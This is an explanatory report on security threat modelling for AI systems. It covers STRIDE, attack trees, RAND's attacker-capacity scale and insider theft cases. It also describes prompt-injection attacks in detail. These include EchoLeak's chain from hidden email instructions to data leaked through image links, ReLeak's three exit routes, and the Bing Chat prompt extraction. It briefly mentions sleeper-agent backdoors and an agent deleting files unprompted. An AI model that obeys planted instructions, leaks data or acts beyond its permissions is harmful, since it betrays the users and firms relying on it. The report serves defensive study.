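# Security threat modelling for AI systems: hackers, criminals, nation-states and social engineering

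## What a threat model is and what makes an AI system different

A threat model describes what is worth protecting in a system, who might attack it and how, what its owners will do about it, and the assumptions behind those answers. Engineers make threat models for software, hardware and organisations, preferably while the design is still easy to change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, in *What is threat modeling?*, defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. A representation can be a formal diagram or a whiteboard sketch, and people can use either to find a flaw before it is built into the system.

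AI systems have the same weaknesses as the ordinary computers they run on. They also have weaknesses of their own, because attackers can reach them through the text they process and their training data. Threat modelling is older than AI systems and is easiest to follow on something simpler.

### The vocabulary, on one file server

Suppose a twelve-person accounting firm keeps its clients' tax records on a single file server in a cupboard. Staff open the files from their desks, or from home through a login page.

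An asset is anything an attacker would want to take, change or disable. The firm's assets include the tax records, the payroll folder and the server's ability to work in the week before a filing deadline. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *adversary* as a person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to. The firm might worry about a criminal gang that encrypts files and sells back the key, or about a departing partner who wants to take the client list.

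A threat is something that could go wrong, such as a stranger reading the tax records. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets it happen, such as the account at this firm that still works two years after its bookkeeper left. NIST's definitions of *vulnerability* cover weak procedures as well as faulty software, and the old account is a procedural weakness, because nobody at the firm is responsible for closing accounts. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability, in this case logging in with the bookkeeper's old password.

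Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is, as in most of the definitions in NIST's *risk* entry. Theft of the tax records through the old account would be ruinous and would take little skill, so the risk is high. A burglar who stole the server would do as much damage, but that is less likely because the server is in a locked cupboard in an occupied building.

The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out. It includes the login page, the network socket in the meeting room, every email attachment that staff save to the server, the backup disk and the cupboard door. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. One runs between the internet and the office network, and another between the general folders and payroll. Microsoft's *Perform secure design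 review and threat modeling* advises designers to examine these boundaries closely, because a request that crosses one often needs a check on who sent it and what that sender may do. Adam Shostack, a consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, explains in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* that he shortened the term to "boundary" in the new edition of his textbook because the word "trust" confuses some learners.

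A security control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or helps recover from an attack. A second login step can prevent the bookkeeper attack, folder permissions limit it, a log of who opened which file helps detect it, and an offline backup helps the firm recover if the intruder destroys anything.

Specialists do not use all these terms consistently. NIST's *threat* entry collects more than twenty definitions, including the likelihood of a harmful event, which most people would call a component of risk. Many of the definitions are broad enough to include accidents, such as a burst pipe. Security work concentrates on adversaries for a reason given in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues: an engineer might dismiss a flaw that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

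### Four questions

Many teams organise the work around four questions, which Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack chose the plain wording deliberately. In *How To Use This Book*, from his 2014 textbook *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, he asked "What are you building?" *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why he changed the question. "You" was a consultant's word that set security staff apart from everyone else. "Building" implied that a team had to analyse the entire product, including parts finished years ago, when it is more useful to study what the team can still change. He asks "What can go wrong?" instead of "What are the threats?" so that people without security training can answer and nobody spends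 the meeting arguing over what a threat is.

For the accounting firm, the first answer is a sketch of the server, the people who use it and the routes by which files come and go. The second is a list of what could go wrong, starting with the old account. The third can include more than repairs, since Shostack names four ways to respond to a risk. The firm could mitigate one risk by adding a second login step, eliminate another by not keeping passport scans it never looks at, accept the small chance of a burglary, and transfer some risk by buying insurance. To answer the fourth question, the partners check that somebody closed the old account.

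According to Tufts University, a group of practitioners, researchers and authors wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto in 2020, based on the same questions. Shostack was one of its fifteen authors. The group changed the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?", which suits organisations that are just starting and might otherwise never finish. Shostack sees the benefit but keeps the original question because "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

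### STRIDE and attack trees

The second question is the hard one, because a team that answers from memory will list only the attacks it remembers. STRIDE is a checklist for this step, written by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg for Microsoft's product teams. In *The threats to our products* (1999), they asked those teams to apply it during design. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the paper appeared in an internal journal and was not made public for more than a decade, though Microsoft staff described the method publicly in the meantime. Each letter stands for a category of threat, and Hernan and colleagues matched each category to the security property it violates.

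| Category | What the attacker does | Property it violates | On the file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user or machine | Authentication: the system knows who its users are | Logs in as the former bookkeeper |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | Alters the bank details on an invoice |
| Repudiation | Acts, then plausibly denies it | Non-repudiation: users cannot disown what they did | Deletes a folder on a server that keeps no log |
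| Information disclosure | Sees data meant for others | Confidentiality: data reaches only its intended readers | Copies the payroll file |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | Availability: the system works when people need it | Fills the disk the night before a deadline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights nobody granted | Authorisation: users do only what the rules allow them | Turns a temporary worker's account into an administrator's |

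A team applies the list to each part of its diagram in turn. In the scheme Hernan and colleagues describe, running programs face all six categories of threat. Stored data and data in transit face mainly tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For people and outside systems, the concerns are spoofing and repudiation.

The categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges. A gang that encrypts a firm's files may spoof a user, elevate its privileges, tamper with data and deny service in a single attack. The overlap matters little in a checklist, because a threat that fits several categories still gets listed. A more serious limit is that a system can fail as a whole even if each of its parts passes the review. Hernan and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, and observe that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems and breaks an assumption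 that one of them relied on. Kohnfelder and Garg also named dangers that software alone could not remove, such as a rogue administrator. Security specialists have since adapted STRIDE for AI, but the original six categories remain the common reference.

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root. Its branches are ways to reach that goal, and each divides into smaller steps. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method to a general audience, using a safe as its main example. Burglars can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be installed badly. They need only one of these methods, so the cost of opening the safe is the cost of the cheapest. Where an attack needs several steps together, their costs are added. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination.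 If the owner pays that person well enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes a threat of violence at $60,000. The defence therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack by $40,000, although the bribe has risen by $60,000.

### The parts of an AI system

If the accounting firm adds an AI assistant that can search the server, summarise clients' letters and draft replies, the answer to the first of the four questions changes. The firm's system now includes a chain of components, most of which the firm will never see.

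The chain starts with training data, the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. Developers gather much of it from the internet and buy or commission the rest. In a training run, many specialised chips process this data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A run for a leading model can last months and depends on software, staff and suppliers as well as chips. It also depends on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that let a developer build a better model than its rivals can.

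Training an AI model produces numbers called weights, which hold the model's abilities and are stored in files that someone can copy. Anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model without its developer's permission.

Most customers use a model through a service and never handle its weights. The service is the software that takes a user's message, adds the developer's standing instructions and any relevant documents, runs the model and returns its answer. Like conventional software, it also checks logins, keeps logs and refuses some requests. An agent is a model that can also act, because the service connects it to tools such as email, a browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out. What an attacker could do with the firm's assistant therefore depends largely on which tools and folders the firm has connected to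 it.

Attackers can strike at different points in this chain. *Threat Modeling AI* (Cox, 2025), a talk that applies Shostack's four questions to AI systems, separates threats during training, chiefly data poisoning, from threats once a model is in use, such as model theft or the extraction of private data. The accounting firm can do something about threats to a model in use, but it depends almost entirely on the developer to deal with those during training.

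### Three differences from ordinary software

A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a client's letter, the assistant's software joins its standing instructions, the employee's request and the letter into a single passage, which the model then continues. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the letter as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview.

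The fault has precedents. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares it to the American telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so that anyone who whistled a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls. Changing the tones or keeping them secret did not fix the problem, which lasted until a new standard in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value.

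Language models have no equivalent so far. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a defence has nothing to enforce because the model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. He sees a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve the problem, while Schneier expects that some researcher eventually will. Neither offers a proof, but both recommend limiting what the system can do, so their disagreement changes little for someone designing a system today. For the accounting firm, this means that every letter a client sends is now part of the attack surface, and that an important trust boundary runs through the middle of the model's input, where nothing reliably enforces it.

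The second difference is that a model's behaviour is learned. A programmer can find and correct the lines of the file server's code that check a password, but a model has no equivalent lines. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights set during training, and even specialists can explain only parts of what those weights do. Someone who can alter the training data may therefore change the behaviour without touching any code, and a reviewer may find nothing that looks wrong. Flaws are also harder to fix, because a developer who trains the model further must then test whether the flaw is gone and whether anything else has changed.

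Finally, the same input can give different outputs, because services usually choose each token partly at random from the more likely candidates. An attack that fails once may therefore succeed when repeated. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that defenders of such systems can offer only statistical assurance. If a hostile letter has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try, an attacker who sends it a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who sees the letter fail once has learned very little. Operators can reduce the randomness, but an attacker can still vary the wording.

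The article overstates the change when it says that generative AI "breaks" traditional threat modelling. If the assistant emails a client's tax return to a stranger, that is still information disclosure. The four questions also still apply, and the article itself uses them to organise its advice. Generative AI does change the evidence a team needs before it can answer the fourth question with any confidence.

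### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and harm by AI

Discussions of "AI security" often treat three different problems as one. The first, and the subject of this report, is attacks on AI systems. For example, a criminal hides an instruction in a letter so that a firm's AI assistant sends out files. The second is attacks by people who use AI as a tool, such as a criminal who has a chatbot write a convincing email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The target of such an attack might be a firm that owns no AI. The third is harmful action by an AI system with no attacker involved. Infosecurity Magazine mentions the worry that OpenClaw, an AI agent, could delete users' files on its own when it has too many permissions.

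NIST draws part of this distinction in a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which treats securing AI systems, defending against AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence as three separate but overlapping areas. Harm that an AI system causes unprompted is not one of them.

A case's cause determines which problem it belongs to. The firm's assistant wiping a folder counts as an attack on an AI system if it was following instructions in a client's letter, but not if it misjudged a request to tidy up. The other two problems matter here where they change the threat to AI systems. Criminals who use AI to search for software flaws can find more of them, at lower cost, in the services that run models, which makes attacks more likely. An AI system that acts against its operator's wishes already has a login, tools and access to the files, much like the departing partner.

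## Who attacks AI systems, and what they are after

The accounting firm worries about its clients' records and what the assistant might send in its name, while the company that trained the assistant's model worries about losing files and ideas that took years to produce. A team that first identifies what it has to lose can more easily work out which attackers have a reason to target it.

### Six assets

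The weights are usually the developer's most concentrated asset. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they combine the chips, data and know-how that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wanted to reproduce such a model would need all those ingredients. Someone who steals the weights needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Developers that publish their weights don't face this threat, because anyone can already download them for free.

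*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve an AI system, for instance its performance or efficiency. Some concern training, such as a better architecture or a new way to clean data at scale. Others improve a model after its main training, or make it cheaper and more capable in use. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

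An attacker can copy training data or change it. Copying harms a developer most when the attacker takes data the developer commissioned, because the developer never had exclusive control of the rest. An attacker who changes the data wants to change how the model behaves.

Users' data includes the questions people type, the files they upload and the records an assistant can search. For the accounting firm, this data is the main thing worth stealing. A popular AI service holds such data from thousands of organisations.

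Computing power is worth stealing because it is expensive. An intruder who takes over a company's cloud account can run jobs on rented chips and leave the company with the bill.

The last asset is the authority given to an agent: its logins, its tools and its permission to use them. The firm's assistant can send email from the firm's address, so an attacker who controls it could send clients new bank details without copying any files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) concludes that integrity is the main property at stake in every part of an agent system, because the harm consists of actions the user did not intend.

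### A stolen model and a stolen idea

Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen research insight helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to build a model with it, but they can use it in successive generations of models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained the method before it was published would have had no model to run. But if the thief could train language models, they could have used the method to make each one much more useful. Otherwise, they could have sold it to someone able to train them.

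A country or company that is short of chips could make up some of the difference by stealing better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of good algorithms offsetting limited hardware. They acknowledge that the example is weaker than DeepSeek's best-known figure suggests, because the $5.6 million the company reported covered only the final training run of one model, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

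The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a compact idea, and experts at the study's workshop said that an insight like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Weights take up terabytes, and a developer can confine them to guarded servers, whereas insights are also in code, slides, messages and employees' memories. Some insights lose their value within weeks because rivals discover the same thing, while others may give an advantage for years, so a developer has to judge which ones are worth keeping secret.

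### What different attackers tend to want

Hobbyists often want to find out whether something can be done, to show others that they did it, or to use a service without paying. A hobbyist with one desktop computer could do little with a frontier model's weights, but posting them online would do permanent damage because the developer could never recall the copies. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

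Criminals want whatever they can turn into money fastest. That might be users' data they can hold to ransom, computing power they can resell, or an agent's permission to make payments. They want model weights and insights only if they can find a buyer.

Industrial spies look for anything that would shorten their employer's development work, including insights, weights, chip designs and product plans. In September 2026, US federal agencies alleged that Chinese AI firms were stealing American competitors' trade secrets on an "industrial scale" to save money and reach the market sooner, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). The accusation comes from one side in a commercial and political contest, but the alleged motive is the usual one for industrial espionage.

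Intelligence services have the widest interests. They may want weights and insights for their own country's developers or armed forces, users' data for what it shows about foreign officials and companies, and lasting access to systems they might later want to disrupt.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, included espionage and data leaks in a September 2026 article on the risks of AI. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries including the United States and Britain, had warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Both warnings mainly concern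 attacks that use AI. Martin notes that reports of software vulnerabilities had since reached record levels, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

American officials have been more explicit about theft from AI companies. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American "super intelligence" technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Each government presents itself as the target and says little about its own operations. A developer with staff and customers in several countries may therefore need to plan for more than one intelligence service.

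### Five sizes of operation

Defenders cannot tell from an attacker's motive how much effort to expect. RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each category describes an operation and covers others that are roughly comparable or somewhat weaker.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
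| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
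| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state help | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states value most |

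The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND treats the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and each includes all the capabilities of those below it.

The scale classifies operations, so one group can appear at several points on it. Experienced hackers who send the same malicious message to everyone they can reach are running an OC1 operation. If the same hackers spend months attacking one company, that operation may reach OC3. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The OC4 figure is plausible given press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, although those operations may have varied greatly in size.

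Security teams often estimate what an attack would cost to develop from scratch, for example $500,000 for a way to break into a web browser. Comparing that estimate with an attacker's budget can be misleading, because a state that already owns such a tool can reuse it for much less.

### How RAND scored what each category can do

RAND then scored how feasible 38 routes to a model's weights would be for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for governments and six were prominent in the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts with experience at frontier organisations and two insider-threat specialists.

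The experts first gave estimates, then saw tentative scores and proposed changes, and finally debated the scores at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score is the researchers' judgement of where expert opinion centred. The researchers disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a given type of attacker if attackers of that type had already carried it out.

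A score describes the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary defences. For the operation to succeed, the weakness must exist, and the attacker must be able to exploit it and willing to accept the cost and risk. An operation counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them takes further steps. The scores are grades, so a 3 does not mean a 60 per cent chance.

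The experts agreed most about conventional hacking and the less capable attackers, from OC1 to OC3. Their opinions varied much more on OC4 and OC5, and on break-ins, suppliers and human spying. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and over access to large numbers of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. Most agreed that nobody could be confident about the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, and that insiders were a serious risk.

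The disagreement about states is hard to settle with public evidence. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If so, anyone who judges states by published cases will underestimate what they can do. But outsiders cannot check this testimony, and the experts may overestimate the threat from states because their work focuses on it.

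Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a simpler procedure for algorithmic insights. Twenty experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, gave a yes-or-no judgement on each route, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible more than how often it would work. The experts rated some routes as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and deceiving staff, all of which depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

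### Why repeated attempts matter

Each of RAND's scores describes a single operation, so a low score can still go with a high overall risk if the attacker tries many times, for example by sending a hostile letter a hundred times. If each operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). To keep the total risk over 20 attempts to 5 per cent, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 0.26 per cent, or one in 390.

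The result depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose that one company in 20 has a certain flaw and that any competent attacker would find it. If 20 competent attackers each choose a different company at random, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If all 20 attack the same company, the chance is still 5 per cent, because either all of them find the flaw or none do. Real attempts fall somewhere between these cases. Attackers learn from failure and change their methods, which raises their chances, while a defender who notices the first attempt can lower the chances of the rest.

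### Position, knowledge, goal and persistence

Chu's survey of agent security leaves out budgets and describes an adversary by four properties:

- Position is where the attacker stands. An external attacker has no access to the system but can place text where an agent will read it. A semi-trusted one has legitimate but limited access, like an ordinary user. A supply-chain attacker can tamper with a model, tool or software library before the victim installs it.
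- Knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, through gray-box, where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, to white-box, which is full access.
- The goal is to break confidentiality, integrity or availability, three of the security properties that STRIDE uses.
- Persistence separates a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions.

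Someone who writes a hostile letter to the accounting firm is an external attacker with black-box knowledge, who may want confidential files and needs one interaction. Chu places the attacker behind a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden backdoor, almost at the other extreme. This attacker works through the supply chain, has white-box access to training, wants to change the model's behaviour and can wait for a trigger.

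The hostile letter might cost nothing to write, so OC1 on RAND's scale describes its writer correctly but doesn't help the firm decide where to look. Chu's four properties are more useful here because they direct the firm to what the assistant reads and which files it can send. RAND's scale is more useful to a developer deciding how much to spend on guarding its weights, because Chu's description does not distinguish a student from an intelligence agency if both are external and want the same file.

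### Cases that do not fit neatly

RAND gives a senior researcher who turns against an AI company as an example of OC3, even if they have no hacking skills or budget. In Chu's scheme, the researcher has white-box knowledge and wants to break confidentiality, but none of the three positions fits someone the company trusts so fully. The survey's separate list of six classes of actor, from developers as the most trusted down to the agent's environment, suits the case better. If a foreign service recruits the researcher, the operation combines an insider's access with a state's resources and belongs in OC4 or OC5.

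Insiders also have uneven access. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. According to the complaint, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. If the allegation is true, the engineer was after insights spoken aloud in meetings he had no authority to attend. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported that prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" when they asked the court to keep him in custody. The charge itself, however, is for interception.

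When a criminal group sells stolen weights or insights to a state, the attacker and the eventual user are different parties. If the group works alone, the theft is an OC3 operation, and defences that stop OC3 should stop it. However, the state may do far more harm with what it buys than the group would. Neither scheme records the buyer. A developer that leaves criminals off its list of attackers because they could not use a training method has overlooked that they could sell it. If the state commissions the theft and lends its tools or legal protection, the operation moves towards OC4.

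A rival company may attack from several positions at once. It can hire spies, which RAND counts under OC3, or recruit the developer's staff. It can also open an account and study the model's answers, which makes it a semi-trusted user with black-box knowledge. Unlike most criminals, it already has the engineers and chips to use what it learns.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how these categories overlap. Prosecutors said that Ding began taking documents while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. A federal court convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material. Some of it described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. This is know-how, but it falls partly outside the definition of an algorithmic insight. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets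 partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the verdict on trade-secret theft but threw out the economic espionage counts, for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. The trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, in words quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

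In October, after the ruling, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. An 11-day trial did not establish that he was working for a state. A security team that notices unusual downloads will know much less about who is behind them, so its response should not depend on knowing this. Google also lost the documents even though the theft was poorly organised.

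### Whether one scale is enough

These cases support the objection that RAND's scale ranks attackers who differ in kind. A disgruntled employee and a ransomware gang are both in OC3, but the employee already has a login and the gang has to obtain one. A company could defend itself well against either and remain open to the other.

RAND accepts that the scale is a simplification but keeps it for two reasons. Developers and policymakers need an ordered list of attackers so that they can require stronger security as models become more dangerous. A company can also use the written definitions to find the category closest to its own concern and adjust from there. RAND groups insiders and criminal groups together in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The security level it recommends for OC3, one of five that match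 the operational capacities, therefore includes the measures needed against both.

The reply works for a large developer that can afford the whole set. It helps less when a small company must choose which half to pay for. The feasibility scores add a complication, because each reflects whichever member of the category is best at that attack. An OC3 score for misusing legitimate access may describe an employee, while the OC3 score for finding a zero-day describes a criminal group. Together, the OC3 scores are a cautious assumption for a company preparing to face every attacker in the category, but they describe an attacker more versatile than most real ones.

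The scale also doesn't capture some differences in kind between attackers. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. A company faces a harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against domestic firms, because that government can act openly, on its own territory and with the law on its side.

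## Attacks through what the model reads

If the accounting firm's assistant reads clients' letters and acts on them, an attacker may be able to get the firm's files by writing a letter, without a password or funding.

### How an outside sentence becomes an instruction

Suppose an employee asks the assistant which clients have written about Friday's deadline. A typical service answers in five steps:

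1. It takes its standing instructions, which describe the assistant's job, tools and rules.
2. It adds the employee's question.
3. It searches the firm's mail and files for relevant passages and pastes them in. The model learned nothing about the firm's clients in training, so it depends on this step, which engineers call retrieval.
4. It converts everything into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token.
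5. If the predicted text includes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out.

The attacker's letter enters at the third step. By the fourth, it is in the same sequence as the firm's own instructions.

Many services mark where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to give instructions more weight than documents. Both measures help, but neither enforces the boundary that David C finds missing. A marker is only more text the model processes, and its effect on the output depends on training. In a basic design, no separate program checks whether a tool request came from the employee or from a stranger's letter.

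David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using access rights the attacker lacks. A stranger who cannot open the firm's client files can still write to the assistant, which can open them.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker types into the system. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and report what stood at the start of the document above. It revealed the hidden instructions that Microsoft had given it, according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*

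In indirect injection, an attacker with no access to the AI system plants text in a web page, email or file that the system will process later. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that used a malicious document. Once a user had asked Copilot about the document, the attacker could send further prompts into the user's chat session, read the replies and decide what to ask next.

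In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous information as research for a spy novel. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which the attacker acts against the wishes of the user rather than the developer. Jailbreaks usually harm the public, while prompt injections usually harm the user by leaking their data or changing their files.

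Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as an example of prompt injection. People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, its developer Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. For the accounting firm, jailbreaking is a minor concern because its employees already have access to the files, but indirect injection is a serious one because anyone can send the firm a letter containing instructions for the model.

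Attacks through a model's input are older than chatbots. From about 2013, researchers showed that small, deliberate changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Simple search programs broke defences against these adversarial images more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues observe that skilled people are still often better than such programs at breaking the defences of language models.

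### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. It can read the emails and files that the employee using it can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let them make Copilot leak this material by sending the employee one email. Reddy and Gujral's case study describes how the attack got through four defences.

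The first was a classifier, a model trained to recognise injection attempts and block them. The researchers worded their email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that the email seemed relevant to. The retrieval system then added the email to Copilot's prompt alongside the firm's internal material, and Copilot followed the email's instructions.

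Those instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive details it could access and write them into a web address in its answer. Whoever runs the website at that address can read the details in the site's log of visits. Microsoft's second defence, a filter that removed outside links from answers, missed a less common way of writing them.

At this stage the employee still had to click the link. The researchers removed that step by having Copilot present the address as the source of an image, since the employee's software loads images automatically. The third defence blocked this by allowing images only from approved addresses. However, one approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched outside pages on request. The researchers routed the image through that service, which delivered the data to their server.

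The fourth defence was the employee, who might have noticed something odd. But the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the leak looked like a broken image.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used the flaw against customers.

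Prompt injection attacks that extract data from production AI systems were known before EchoLeak, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Unlike EchoLeak, these earlier attacks generally needed the victim to click.

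### ReLeak: three more exits

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the team that found EchoLeak and part of the company that bought Aim Security in 2025. Each attack starts with an email containing hidden instructions. The victim never opens the email, but Copilot reads it and follows the instructions when the victim next asks an ordinary work question. The attacks differ in how they send the data out, as Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

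| Exit | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Copilot put the data in an image's address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when the browser loaded the image | 15 November |
| Saved file | Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link | 11 November |
| Code | Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to an outside server | 17 September |

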